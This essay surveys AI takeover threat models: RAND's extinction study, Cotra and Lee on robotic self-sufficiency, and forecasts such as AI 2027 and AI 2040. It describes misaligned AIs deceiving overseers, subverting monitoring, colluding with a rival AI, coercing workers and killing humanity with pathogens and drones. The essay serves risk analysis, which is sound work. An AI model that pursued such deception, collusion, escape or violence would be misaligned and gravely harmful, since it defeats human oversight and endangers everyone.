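An AI that killed the people who keep it running, or made enemies of them, would soon shut down unless machines could do their work. On this view, automating power stations, mines and chip plants matters most, and an automated army is only one of the things that it makes possible.

### Turchin's world without miracles

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, a writer on extinction risks, accepts that molecular machines of the kind Yudkowsky describes would suit an exterminating AI very well, because they would be quick, secret and independent of people. Ordinary robots lack most of these advantages. People would see the factories being built and could attack them. Meanwhile, the AI's computers would sit in a few data centers that people could bomb or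 cut off from the grid, and rival AIs would have time to catch up.

Turchin thinks an AI could kill everyone even in a world without nanotechnology or superintelligence. He considers this case because many people doubt that either is possible. The AI would first take over one country, perhaps by advising a politician who wins an election or by staging a coup, and would rule through human puppets. It would then have robots build more robots until the country's industry no longer needed people. Finally it would attack the rest of the world with several engineered pathogens at once, nuclear strikes on anything that could retaliate, and drone swarms to hunt the survivors.

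Getting weapons is the easier part of this plan. Turchin doesn't expect nuclear commanders to put an AI in charge of their missiles, because they are very cautious and would fear a hack. But an AI that secretly ran the government would get access to the missiles anyway. His humanoid robots are there to operate machinery designed for human hands, not to fight.

Building the robot industry is the hardest step to believe. Turchin guesses that it might take around a year, with chip plants as the main difficulty, and he expects the AI to hide much of the industry underground. He says it would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. Foreign intelligence agencies would almost certainly notice the ore, fuel and cooling that an industry that large would need, and Turchin concedes that hiding it could be difficult. A much smaller industry would be easier to hide, but he doesn't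 work out how small it could be and still keep the AI running.

### RAND's four requirements

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, arrived at a similar requirement although they began as skeptics. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to prove it wrong. They defined extinction as the death of every human being and asked only whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

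They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. Pathogens worried them more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still spare more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team also found that releasing a few hundred megatons of certain very potent greenhouse gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

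*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), lists four things an AI would need: the objective of causing extinction, access to the physical systems that do the damage, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. The last of these matters in the pathogen scenario because, once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down", and the AI would stop working before it reached the last survivors.

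This requirement fits the greenhouse gas scenario less well. The gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would presumably keep heating the planet long after the AI's servers had failed. The team's minimum requirements for this scenario are large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the intent to kill, and they do not mention the AI's survival. An AI that did not care whether it survived might therefore manage without an industrial base. But in most takeover scenarios the AI wants to do something with the world afterwards, so it would have to keep itself running.

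### What self-sufficiency would involve

In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, Ajeya Cotra makes the requirement more exact with her idea of self-sufficient AI. Her test is whether the AI, with its chips, robots and power plants, could keep copying itself if every human suddenly died.

The definition requires machines to actually do the work, as well as be able to do it. If an AI could run the power grid but people still build and repair the power plants, the AI is not self-sufficient. Cotra allows that it might still find a creative way to cope after a sudden catastrophe. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in this industry by more than a couple of years. AI companies and chipmakers already like new technology and face less regulation than firms that sell to the public, and an AI company could take over the work of suppliers that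 were slow to automate.

The AI's most urgent task would be to keep the power on and repair the machines that supply it. For a while, it could run more copies of itself by making its software more efficient. After that, its robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power sources. To keep growing, the AI would also need substitutes for materials that ran short, ways to cope with heat and pollution from its own factories, and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects much of this to require new science.

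Running industry without people is more than an AI would need to do just to outlive humanity. It would have no competitors, so if it had a few years' supply of chips and spare parts, it could learn to make new ones, even if it made them slowly and badly. It would still have to repair failed transformers promptly, though it could delay preparing for geomagnetic storms.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

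A few months later, in another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra distinguished the point at which machines can barely manage alone from the point at which people only get in the way. In her farming example, a modern farm would produce nothing if nobody could work on it, however many tractors and combine harvesters it had. Farm machinery will reach adequacy when it can produce at least something by itself. It will reach parity when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Computers have already passed the point of supremacy in chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a strong computer.

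Let B be a sector's output when people and machines work together, M its output with machines alone, and P its output with people alone. Then:

- adequacy means M > 0
- parity means M > P
- supremacy means M > B

People and machines usually need each other, so B is often far larger than M and P combined. An industry can therefore reach parity while still depending very heavily on people. Suppose a chip industry makes 100 units a year with both, 5 with people alone and none with machines alone. Removing the machines would cut its output by 95%, yet it hasn't reached adequacy. If the machines improved until they could make 6 units by themselves, the industry would reach parity, but losing its people would still cut its output by 94%.

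Cotra applies the three degrees to AI research and to AI production, by which she means chips, chip-making equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Bare self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in AI production.

She thought AIs were already very close to adequacy at AI research, and said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they had reached it. It would be hard to tell, since no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it. She expected research adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. In another Planned Obsolescence post from early 2026, she gave about a 10% chance that AIs would do all AI research by the end of the year.

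Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post mostly about software engineering (SWE), gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Cotra expects production parity to follow research parity because AIs developed through automated research would need far less data to learn new skills, such as controlling robots and making chips. The remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

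The two and a half years between her medians may overstate the time people would have between the two milestones. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, so adding one step to another moves the median for the later milestone out by more than the added step's typical length. The Redwood post gives an example from its author's own forecasts. His medians for research parity and for AI that beats top human experts are about three and a half years apart, but if research parity arrives before 2035, his median wait is only about 1.75 years.

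### When armies would be fully automated

Cotra expects every country to rely entirely on an automated military once AI reaches production supremacy, a stage she describes as well past barely self-sufficient AI. To reach it, AI would have to master an enormous range of physical and scientific work, from mining to semiconductor manufacturing. She argues that AI would then also do better without people at practically any physical task whose result an outsider could check, such as putting an object into space or blowing something up. Soldiers would be as useless to an automated army as a human partner is to a chess computer, and a state that kept them would presumably fall behind one that didn't. Cotra says AI systems could trivially take over the world at that stage if they wanted to.

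A takeover would therefore be easy at production supremacy, but one might work much earlier. The army could also be automated earlier or later than industry. A government might automate its army first because it will pay a great deal to keep soldiers alive, while a factory owner compares the cost of a robot with a worker's wage. Or voters might insist on human officers long after those officers had become a handicap.

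The Redwood author combines industry and war in a single milestone, the point when AIs match people at everything needed to maintain and improve the AI supply chain and to win wars, including strategy, tactics and logistics. His median forecast is late 2034. People would still be useful in both industry and war at that point, but an AI force might already be very hard for them to beat.

Parity also matters more than adequacy in a long war between AI and people. In the chip example, machines that could make one unit a year alone would have reached adequacy. They might survive if everyone suddenly died, but they would be losing while people were alive and making five units a year. Only at parity could they outproduce people who had lost the help of their own machines, and they would need a larger margin if some AIs stayed loyal and helped people. An AI that could kill nearly everyone with a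 pathogen within weeks might need only adequacy, because it would not have to outproduce people.

### Hands or brains

Timothy B. Lee thinks all these dates are much too early. In his Asterisk debate with Cotra, much of the disagreement is about robots. She puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at better than even. He puts it below 10% within twenty years, gives a median of fifty years, and sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

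Cotra says companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. But according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and most customers want them for research or marketing. Cotra suspects that the robots' main shortcoming is their software, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars.

Lee puts more of the blame on robots' bodies. A human hand has many touch sensors, can move precisely, and can judge how hard to grip. He says robots can dance fairly easily but have difficulty picking something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack even the sensors needed to collect training data about touch. She also gave the usual reply, that other sensors might make up for this, as lidar and radar help self-driving cars whose cameras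 are worse than human eyes.

Either explanation could account for the poor performance that Epoch AI describes. One useful test would be to have a skilled person operate the same robot by remote control. If the person could use it to replace a pump and the robot's own software couldn't, the body would be good enough. Cotra would also like to know whether someone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million. If so, such hands may be lacking because there is too little demand for them, rather than because nobody knows how to build them. Lee himself thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, although people might have to redesign machines with bigger knobs.

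This affects how much warning people would get. If robots are limited by their bodies, companies will have to replace today's robots with better ones, which everyone will be able to see. If they are limited by their software, robots could accumulate for years in warehouses and homes without being much use, then become capable almost at once. A RAND paper on robotics and advanced AI warns of this possibility, with millions of robots "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

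### Repair

Lee worries at least as much about keeping robots working. A human body can work for decades with food and rest, and it heals from minor injuries such as a cut finger. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee says a robot isn't worth having if one motor in its elbow wears out every week.

Lee bases this partly on Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects the reasons are reliability, maintenance and thin profit margins. He expects humanoids to take even longer. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million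 or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

Cotra asked Lee whether he would accept a forecast based on steady growth if production of good robots doubled every year. Lee agreed that costs fall quite predictably as production rises, but said that repairability doesn't improve predictably. He compared it to Waymo's self-driving software, which handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, when nobody could tell how long it would take to deal with the rest.

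Starship's experience is good evidence about what companies will buy, but weaker evidence about what machines could do in a world without people. In that world, a clumsy robot would only have to do more work between breakdowns than other robots put into fixing it. It wouldn't have to be cheaper than a human worker. Suppose a robot runs for 100 hours and then needs 10 hours of robot labor, including the labor that goes into its new parts. That leaves 90 hours for mining, building and everything else. If the repair took 120 hours, the whole fleet would gradually stop working.

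Lee says that an AI needing only a thousand robots could get by with ones that broke down every week, since it could constantly repair or replace them. An AI that needed tens of millions would have a much harder time. Companies' buying decisions still matter, because they determine how many robots there would be on the day people disappeared.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving behind all the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to get the chip plants running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and may never have written it down.

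Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because doing so is profitable, and that future AIs may be much better than people at learning unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments, even if they do them badly at first.

Lee doubts that replacing a chip plant's workers would be profitable. It would save their salaries, but it might not make chips any faster, and the plant's owners have probably automated most of the routine work already. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and Collier noted that plans to make chips in the United States keep running into a shortage of trained people. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but he thinks the missing expertise may be hard to write down, and therefore hard to automate.

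Collier also argued that the profit motive to automate is strong at a leading chip plant but may be weak at the thousands of obscure suppliers behind it, whose products an AI would need too. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to become able to do most of these jobs at about the same time, as language models did with writing essays, programming and answering history questions.

Lee's thought experiment is harsher than the situation an AI would probably face. In it, the rest of humanity has to start from textbooks, whereas an AI that had planned ahead could have spent years advising engineers, reading maintenance logs and watching repairs. The AI would also have some time to restart the plants, because installed chips can run for years. But if the restart took decades, the AI would run out of working chips first.

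### How many people could fill the gaps

An AI doesn't have to replace everyone if some people will work for it. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what the AI told them. The workers' hands would make up for the shortage of good robotic ones. Using workers would also reduce the problem of unwritten knowledge, because the AI would only need to know what to tell them.

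Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. But he thought it would take far more than a thousand people, and first suggested tens of millions. Cotra said she was picturing millions of robots, with only thousands of people doing the remaining odd jobs. Lee still thought thousands of people were too few. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Those people would have to be spread out, since getting ore from a mine in Chile, for example, would require someone at that mine.

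Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI population running takes tens of millions of people. If the number is 30 million and machines take over 99% of their work, the rest would still take the equivalent of 300,000 full-time workers. They would be scattered over thousands of sites on several continents, so an AI would find it much harder to guard or threaten them than a thousand people living next to one data center.

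Cotra considers this number important for judging the danger, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number. Once it falls to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI could meet its needs with a small group of coerced or willing people.

Cotra and Lee also allow for a route that doesn't depend on robots, in which very capable AIs might direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Cotra doesn't think anyone can justify giving this a very low probability. Lee thinks that sufficiently smart AI would probably find some such technology, but that developing it might take decades.

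### Control while people still do the work

An AI would need self-sufficiency much more to kill everyone than to rule them. Turchin says an AI could gain sole control of the world without any robots by enslaving people. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep robust control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues, in response to the RAND report, that an AI already in control could order one part of the population to kill another, or give a few people a false reason for making a weapon. The AI would also not need to hurry, since it might have billions of years. If this is right, the RAND report's conditions are what an AI needs to finish killing people, and it could take power long before it met them. It could then have people build the machines that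 would replace them.

If power station workers could shut the AI down by going on strike, people could still regain control, and the takeover would be incomplete. Turchin points out that an AI needs a constant supply of electricity and humans don't. But people in a large city need it for water pumps, hospitals and refrigerated food, so workers who shut down the grid would endanger their own families within days. An AI with its own generators and stored fuel might well hold out longer than the city.

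A few engineers who quietly sabotaged an AI's generators could harm it more than a general strike. An AI that wanted to stay in control would therefore have good reason to automate its power supply first, and could leave people running the chip plants for years. That would take much less automation than Cotra's production adequacy requires, though the AI would still need some way to make people keep working.

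Lee hopes that people wouldn't accept orders from an AI through an earpiece. They might refuse if they knew the orders came from an AI, but many would probably follow the same instructions if they thought an ordinary employer had given them.

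## What the scenario forecasts of 2024 and 2025 assume about military robots

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known takeover scenario of recent years, people take an AI's orders quite readily. The AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to tell workers, who are attracted by high salaries, exactly how to build robot factories. Two years later the robots can manage without the workers, and the AI kills almost everyone.

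A scenario forecast is a story that assigns dates to future events. Its writers don't have to argue for a threshold of military automation, but they have to decide who has which weapons in which year, and those decisions show how much automation they think a takeover needs. To write their scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

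### Losing control before the robots exist

OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027. By September its newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and it is misaligned. The company's safety researchers find signs of the misalignment, and someone leaks their memo to the press. In October a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model, because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

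By December, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. The AI still has no army. Mass production of robots starts only in 2028, when the generals also agree to take people out of the loop.

The same passage explains why Agent-5 doesn't attack at once. An open coup might work, but people could probably still "pull the plug". The government and OpenBrain had agreed in August on an emergency shutdown system for data centers. Agent-5 therefore tries to influence the politicians and executives who could order a shutdown.

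In *AI 2027*, the AI crosses a political threshold in December 2027, when the people who could stop it have become very unlikely to try. It crosses a physical threshold later, when they would fail if they tried. The political threshold requires no military automation, and neither does the early loss of control that Carl Shulman describes.

The earlier date depends on persuasion. AI 2027 doesn't assume that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything, and says its story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable for a few months, since the officials already want to trust the AI and are afraid of China, but it is harder to believe for the year or more before the robots could defend the data centers. An earlier leak nearly stopped the project, as two changed votes on the committee would have reversed the decision to continue.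 Another leak in 2028 might succeed, but in the story none comes, because Agent-5 has subverted the monitoring and makes sure that no alarming evidence appears. If it made one serious mistake, people would still have the means to shut it down.

### One AI with two arsenals

In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-5 warns the US military in 2028 that China is using AI to build new drones, robots and hypersonic missiles and to prepare a nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver weapons that can counter these threats within a few months. The generals overcome their discomfort and speed up Agent-5's deployment throughout the armed forces and the arms industry. In Beijing, DeepCent's AI makes the same argument about the Americans. The two AIs have already agreed to support each other against humans.

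Both countries then create special economic zones, where the government waives most regulations and an AI plans production. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the new capacity goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month.

By 2029 the two powers have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison infantry before anyone notices them, and bird-sized drones to hunt the insect-sized ones. They also have new nuclear missiles and interceptors. The two countries never use this equipment in a war with each other. The AIs negotiate a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It combines the goals of the two misaligned AIs and has no rival left, but the humans believe that it will look after both nations.

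Unlike an AI that controls only part of one army, Consensus-1 does not face loyal machines or hostile foreign ones. But the scenario works only if rival AIs prefer sharing the world to fighting over it and can hold each other to the bargain. The scenario suggests that they could enforce it by gradually replacing themselves with Consensus-1. If one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran Consensus-1, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure.

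Between equals, that is strong protection. If each side has a strength of 100, the side that breaks the agreement has 70 and faces 130. It protects a weaker partner less well. If the United States were five times as strong as China, it would have 350 at that stage and face only 250, so it could still gain by cheating. The two sides would be level once the replacement was 40% complete:

5 × (1 − 0.4) = 5 × 0.4 + 1

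This crudely treats infrastructure as fighting strength, but it suggests that an AI with the weaker arsenal would take a serious risk in the early stages.

*AI 2027* says that in late 2029 everyone knows the AIs could easily overpower them, so this is the latest plausible date for the physical threshold. Consensus-1 waits about six more months to be sure of winning. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. They spread quietly until almost everyone is infected, and then a chemical spray triggers them. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines, though the sailors would be very hard to reach if the submarines were submerged.

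Robots do surprisingly little fighting in these forecasts. AI takes over command and weapons design in 2028, and robots gradually replace human workers in manufacturing. The forecasts hardly discuss military logistics. Holding territory is never a problem for the AI, because people cooperate before the attack and almost nobody is left to control afterwards. The AI needs robots mainly to keep itself running after the attack, so it could perhaps have killed most of humanity in 2028, but it would then have had trouble surviving.

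### Slower AI and faster robots

AI 2027 also has a happier ending, in which the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their memories, so they have to message each other in English. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies, and shut the model down. They then build a series of safer models whose reasoning people can read, at least at first.

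In the slowdown ending, only the AI research slows down. In February 2028 both governments announce special economic zones, and OpenBrain starts converting car factories. Forecasts in the story put robot production at a million a month by mid-2028, about half a year earlier than in the race ending. By May the new robots match or exceed human dexterity in most kinds of movement, and the Pentagon gets the first ones. Most robots go to factories and building sites, but many are drones and missiles. The robot army is still much smaller than human armies, though its technology is far more advanced.

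People survive in this ending, even though their armed forces automate at least as quickly, because the AI running the American machines is aligned with the people who oversee it. In a note on how someone might seize power, the authors say that once an army run by AI becomes stronger than the human one, hard power depends on who controls the AI rather than on what soldiers are willing to fight for. They state this military threshold clearly but don't estimate how large such an army would have to be.

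China's AI, however, is misaligned, and it secretly offers the American AI a deal in which it would betray China in exchange for resources in space. The American AI accepts and tells the White House. Around 2030, China's AI sabotages the government's attempt to suppress mass protests, and a bloodless coup, assisted by drones, overthrows the Communist Party. Elections follow, and eventually a world government under obvious American control. So even in the happier ending, an AI helps to overthrow a government that trusted it, and the machines seem to be numerous enough that nobody fights back.

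Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't recommend either course. They think the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about how quickly researchers could align an AI.

### Scenarios with fewer robots, or later ones

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thinks AGI is plausible by 2027 and superintelligence could follow by the end of the decade. He expects AIs to replace human managers in directing factory workers, and robots to replace the workers soon afterwards. He thinks drone swarms and robot armies would be important, but only the start of a much larger change in weapons.

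In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever controlled superintelligence could quite possibly overthrow the US government without any robots, by hacking military systems, persuading generals, or paying someone to make a biological weapon. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also think a takeover would not require robots. Aschenbrenner gives robots a larger role in competition between states, where he argues that a lead of a few years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

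*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a February 2025 story by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, also has the fighting happen before most of the robots are built. A misaligned AI escapes its developers' control, provokes a war between the United States and China, and releases engineered pathogens. It builds up its own industry at remote sites. The human armies do much of the damage to each other, so the AI doesn't need to command either of them openly. It does have to keep some industry running through the disaster, with far fewer machines than Consensus-1 has in 2030. Clymer's story depends much less on robot production than the other story does, and much more on the AI's ability to manipulate governments.

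Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040*, which also appeared in early 2025, has no violent AI takeover. By 2027 researchers know how to train a model so that it accepts later changes to its goals. In the early 2030s, people still make the strategic decisions in companies and governments. Robots spread through the economy over the following decade, and people gradually stop mattering to the contest for power.

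Laine's robot industry also grows more slowly. By 2040 the machines on Mars are on course to cover the planet by 2055. A reader calculated that if the industry there started with one square mile, it would need about 26 doublings to cover Mars's surface of about 55 million square miles, or one a year from around 2030. The reader found that rate reasonable for technology a little better than today's, but expected superintelligence to design machines that double in a week or less. Laine replied that AI research does become extremely fast after 2028, but that by then a lack of intelligence limits almost nothing.

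The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels sorts its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Neither measure indicates much about armed forces, so the table leaves them out.

| Scenario | When the build-up happens | Who builds the machines | What AI or robots take over | Force used | When people can no longer win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2028–2030 | Human workers under AI direction, then robots; a million robots a month by the end of 2028 | Command, weapons design, manufacturing | Pathogens, then drones | Politically December 2027; physically by late 2029 |
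| The same, slowdown ending | From February 2028 | Converted car factories; a forecast million a month by mid-2028 | Weapons design, factory work, part of the armed forces | A drone-assisted coup in China | Americans keep control of their AI; China's rulers lose theirs by about 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner | After AGI, from the late 2020s | Human workers under AI direction, then robots | Research, then industry and weapons | Hacking, persuasion or new weapons | Possibly as soon as superintelligence exists |
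| Clymer | Within about two years of early 2025 | The AI, at remote sites | Research and hacking first, industry later | A provoked war, then pathogens | Before robots are widespread |
| Laine | Mostly the 2030s | Companies and states | Most of the economy by 2040 | No AI takeover by force | No single date |

### Where the million robots come from

The main criticism of these scenarios is that they assert the build-up without deriving it. This is largely right about *AI 2027*, although it does give some reasoning. *AI 2027* notes that the United States builds about a million cars a month, so someone who bought a tenth of the car factories and converted them might make 100,000 robots a month. Reaching a million a month would require the equivalent of every car factory in the country, or robots that are much easier to make than cars. *AI 2027* doesn't break the figure down further.

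They also compare how long different economies and populations take to double in size. The human economy doubles about every twenty years. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so they think a fully robotic economy might double about that fast. Some plant and insect populations double within weeks, and bacteria within hours. These comparisons show that very fast growth is physically possible, but not when factories would achieve it.

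The authors write that growth in their story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32-fold. If the economy now doubles every 20 years, it would then double about every 7.6 months. Suppose that robot output grows at this rate from a million a month at the end of 2028. The number made over the 18 months to mid-2030 would be

(7.6 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(18 ÷ 7.6) − 1) ≈ 46 million,

or about one robot for every 180 people. That isn't nearly enough to fill large parts of the ocean and cover the prairies and ice caps with factories, as the machines do in the story by that time. Either growth becomes far quicker in 2029, or the robots are building other machines at an extraordinary rate. The authors allow for both, but they don't show the steps.

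The takeover may not need an industry that large. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running, and if each robot could do one person's work, 46 million robots might be about enough to replace them. However, the AI of 2030 would be much larger, and some of the robots would have worn out. The story would still be easier to defend if it ended with 46 million robots instead of an ocean full of them.

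The authors reply that nobody can derive such a future, but that a concrete guess is still useful. They say their forecasts up to 2026 rest on measured trends and that everything later is much less certain. Even the pace of AI progress in 2027 could be five times faster or slower. They compare predicting what a superintelligence would do to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They described one way it could win in detail, because readers would have learned little from an argument that it would find some way, and they offered prizes for the best alternatives. When a reporter asked Kokotajlo what life would be like in 2030, he admitted that he wasn't sure, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

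That is a good defense of the plot, since strategy against a superior opponent is unpredictable, but a weaker defense of the production figures. Analysts can count factories, motors and machine tools, and estimate how fast a government at war could redirect them. Kokotajlo did offer evidence of this kind in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that car factories make many of the parts robots need and that countries have converted civilian factories to military production before. He thinks superintelligences could run the best existing robots from a data center, or coach unskilled workers through the job, and so create a robot economy within months. The wartime conversions show that factories can change products quickly, but they are weaker evidence about products that nobody has yet made in large numbers.

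The forecast's record so far doesn't settle this either. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who rewrote much of the original scenario to make it livelier, credits it with predicting the rapid spread of coding agents in early 2026. That is a reason to take its authors seriously about software, but the robots don't appear in the scenario until 2028, so nobody can yet check the predictions about them.

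### When defenders also have AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized the ending on different grounds. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that a biological attack is far from certain to succeed, and asks what would happen if both sides had the benefits of advanced AI instead of only the attacker. The scenario itself supports his objection, because its doctors can cure most diseases by late 2029, and a society with medicine that advanced should also be better at detecting and stopping an epidemic.

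If the pathogens failed, the robots would have to kill people directly. Tens of millions of robots would face a real war against about eight billion people, even if the people were badly armed. The takeover in *AI 2027* therefore requires little military automation partly because the biological weapons work so well.

There is a strong reply to Buterin's objection, however. Consensus-1 designed the medicines, runs the factories that make them, and has captured governments and the media, so it could leave a gap in the defenses that nobody else would be able to find. The objection would have more force if some people still had capable AI of their own, but the scenario removes that possibility in 2029, when the rival AIs merge.

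### Later dates

The authors have repeatedly said that people took the year in the title too literally. In a November 2025 note, they say that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median at the time for an AI that could do all the coding done by the best engineers was 2030. In July 2025 the team changed its forecasting model, which made the median a year and a half later.

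Kokotajlo's dates are still early. In July he told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. In his team's new scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, two to three years later than in the old scenario. If every later event moved by the same amount, robot production would reach a million a month in 2031 and the attack would come in 2032 or 2033. The team hasn't published a table of dates shifted in this way.

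There is no strong reason to expect drone makers, robot companies and armies to slow down if superintelligence is delayed. If it arrives in 2030, there will probably be more robots and automated weapons than in December 2027. That could shorten the time between the political and physical thresholds, when people could still change their minds and switch the AI off.

### A treaty to limit robots

The AI Futures Project's new scenario, *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, describes what its authors think the United States and China should do. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. In the scenario, the two governments make a deal that each can verify, let AI improve only until it matches top human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors think there is a 5 to 20% chance that something like this will happen. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even if it does,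 there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Plan A doesn't stop the robots. Its economy roughly doubles every year, robots put up new apartment buildings, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. But governments do agree to severe limits on robot production. According to *Introducing Plan A*, they confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Alexander gives an example of what they fear. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, then after ten years the ratio between them would have changed by a factor of

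(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9,

and the United States could easily crush China. On this reasoning, the growth rate of industry is itself a military quantity that needs arms control, whatever the factories happen to be making.

The same logic applies to misaligned AI, which the plan only partly guards against. The plan's AIs run in data centers where guards search visitors for memory sticks and connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. This would stop an AI from escaping, but an AI that operates the robots in an economic zone can act outside the data center without copying itself. The main protection would be the AIs from other companies and countries that monitor it, and they would have to recognize a harmful order among billions of ordinary ones.

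Another safeguard covers computers more clearly than robots. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, the scenario has China put its new data centers in Canada and the United States put its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers before its rival could seize them, which would slow a new race to superintelligence. The robots would remain unless governments agreed to destroy them too, and whoever had working AI could use them. The summary is mostly admiring, but its author wishes the team had explained its robotics forecasts in more detail.

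Around 2040 in the scenario, people become very certain that the AIs are aligned and give them final control over nuclear weapons, so that no human leader can start a war. Elected politicians and other human rulers still decide ordinary policy. Any AI given this control has crossed every threshold with its owners' permission. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept this because they expect the previous decade of research to have proved, or nearly proved, that the AIs are aligned. If the researchers were wrong, the AI would already have the weapons, and an economy that had run almost entirely on machines for several years.

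## How fast robots could be built before and after human-level AI

The faster AI could build new robots, the less an army's existing machines matter. If an AGI could get ten million robots built within a year, a misaligned AGI would have little need for today's drones and ground robots, and a country that kept its army fully human would gain about a year of safety. If the same robots took fifteen years, the AI would have to wait, depend on people, or use whatever machines people had already built and connected to its software.

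Published guesses about how long a robot buildup would take range from about a year to a couple of decades. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about who plans the factories and who works in them.

### People as the first robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, gives the best outline of how the growth might go. They define an industrial explosion as accelerating growth that starts once robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to come after AI has automated cognitive work and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of an AI as soon as it is trained, but would need years to make millions of humanoid robots even with a perfect design.

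In the first of their three stages, people do the physical work under an AI's direction, as in *AI 2027*, and the AI also improves how whole factories run. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold, for three reasons. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, so good coaching might double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. And office workers who have lost their jobs to AI could double the number of manual workers. That makes

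2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

which they round down to 10. The forum version of the note, also called *The industrial explosion*, allows a few years for this.

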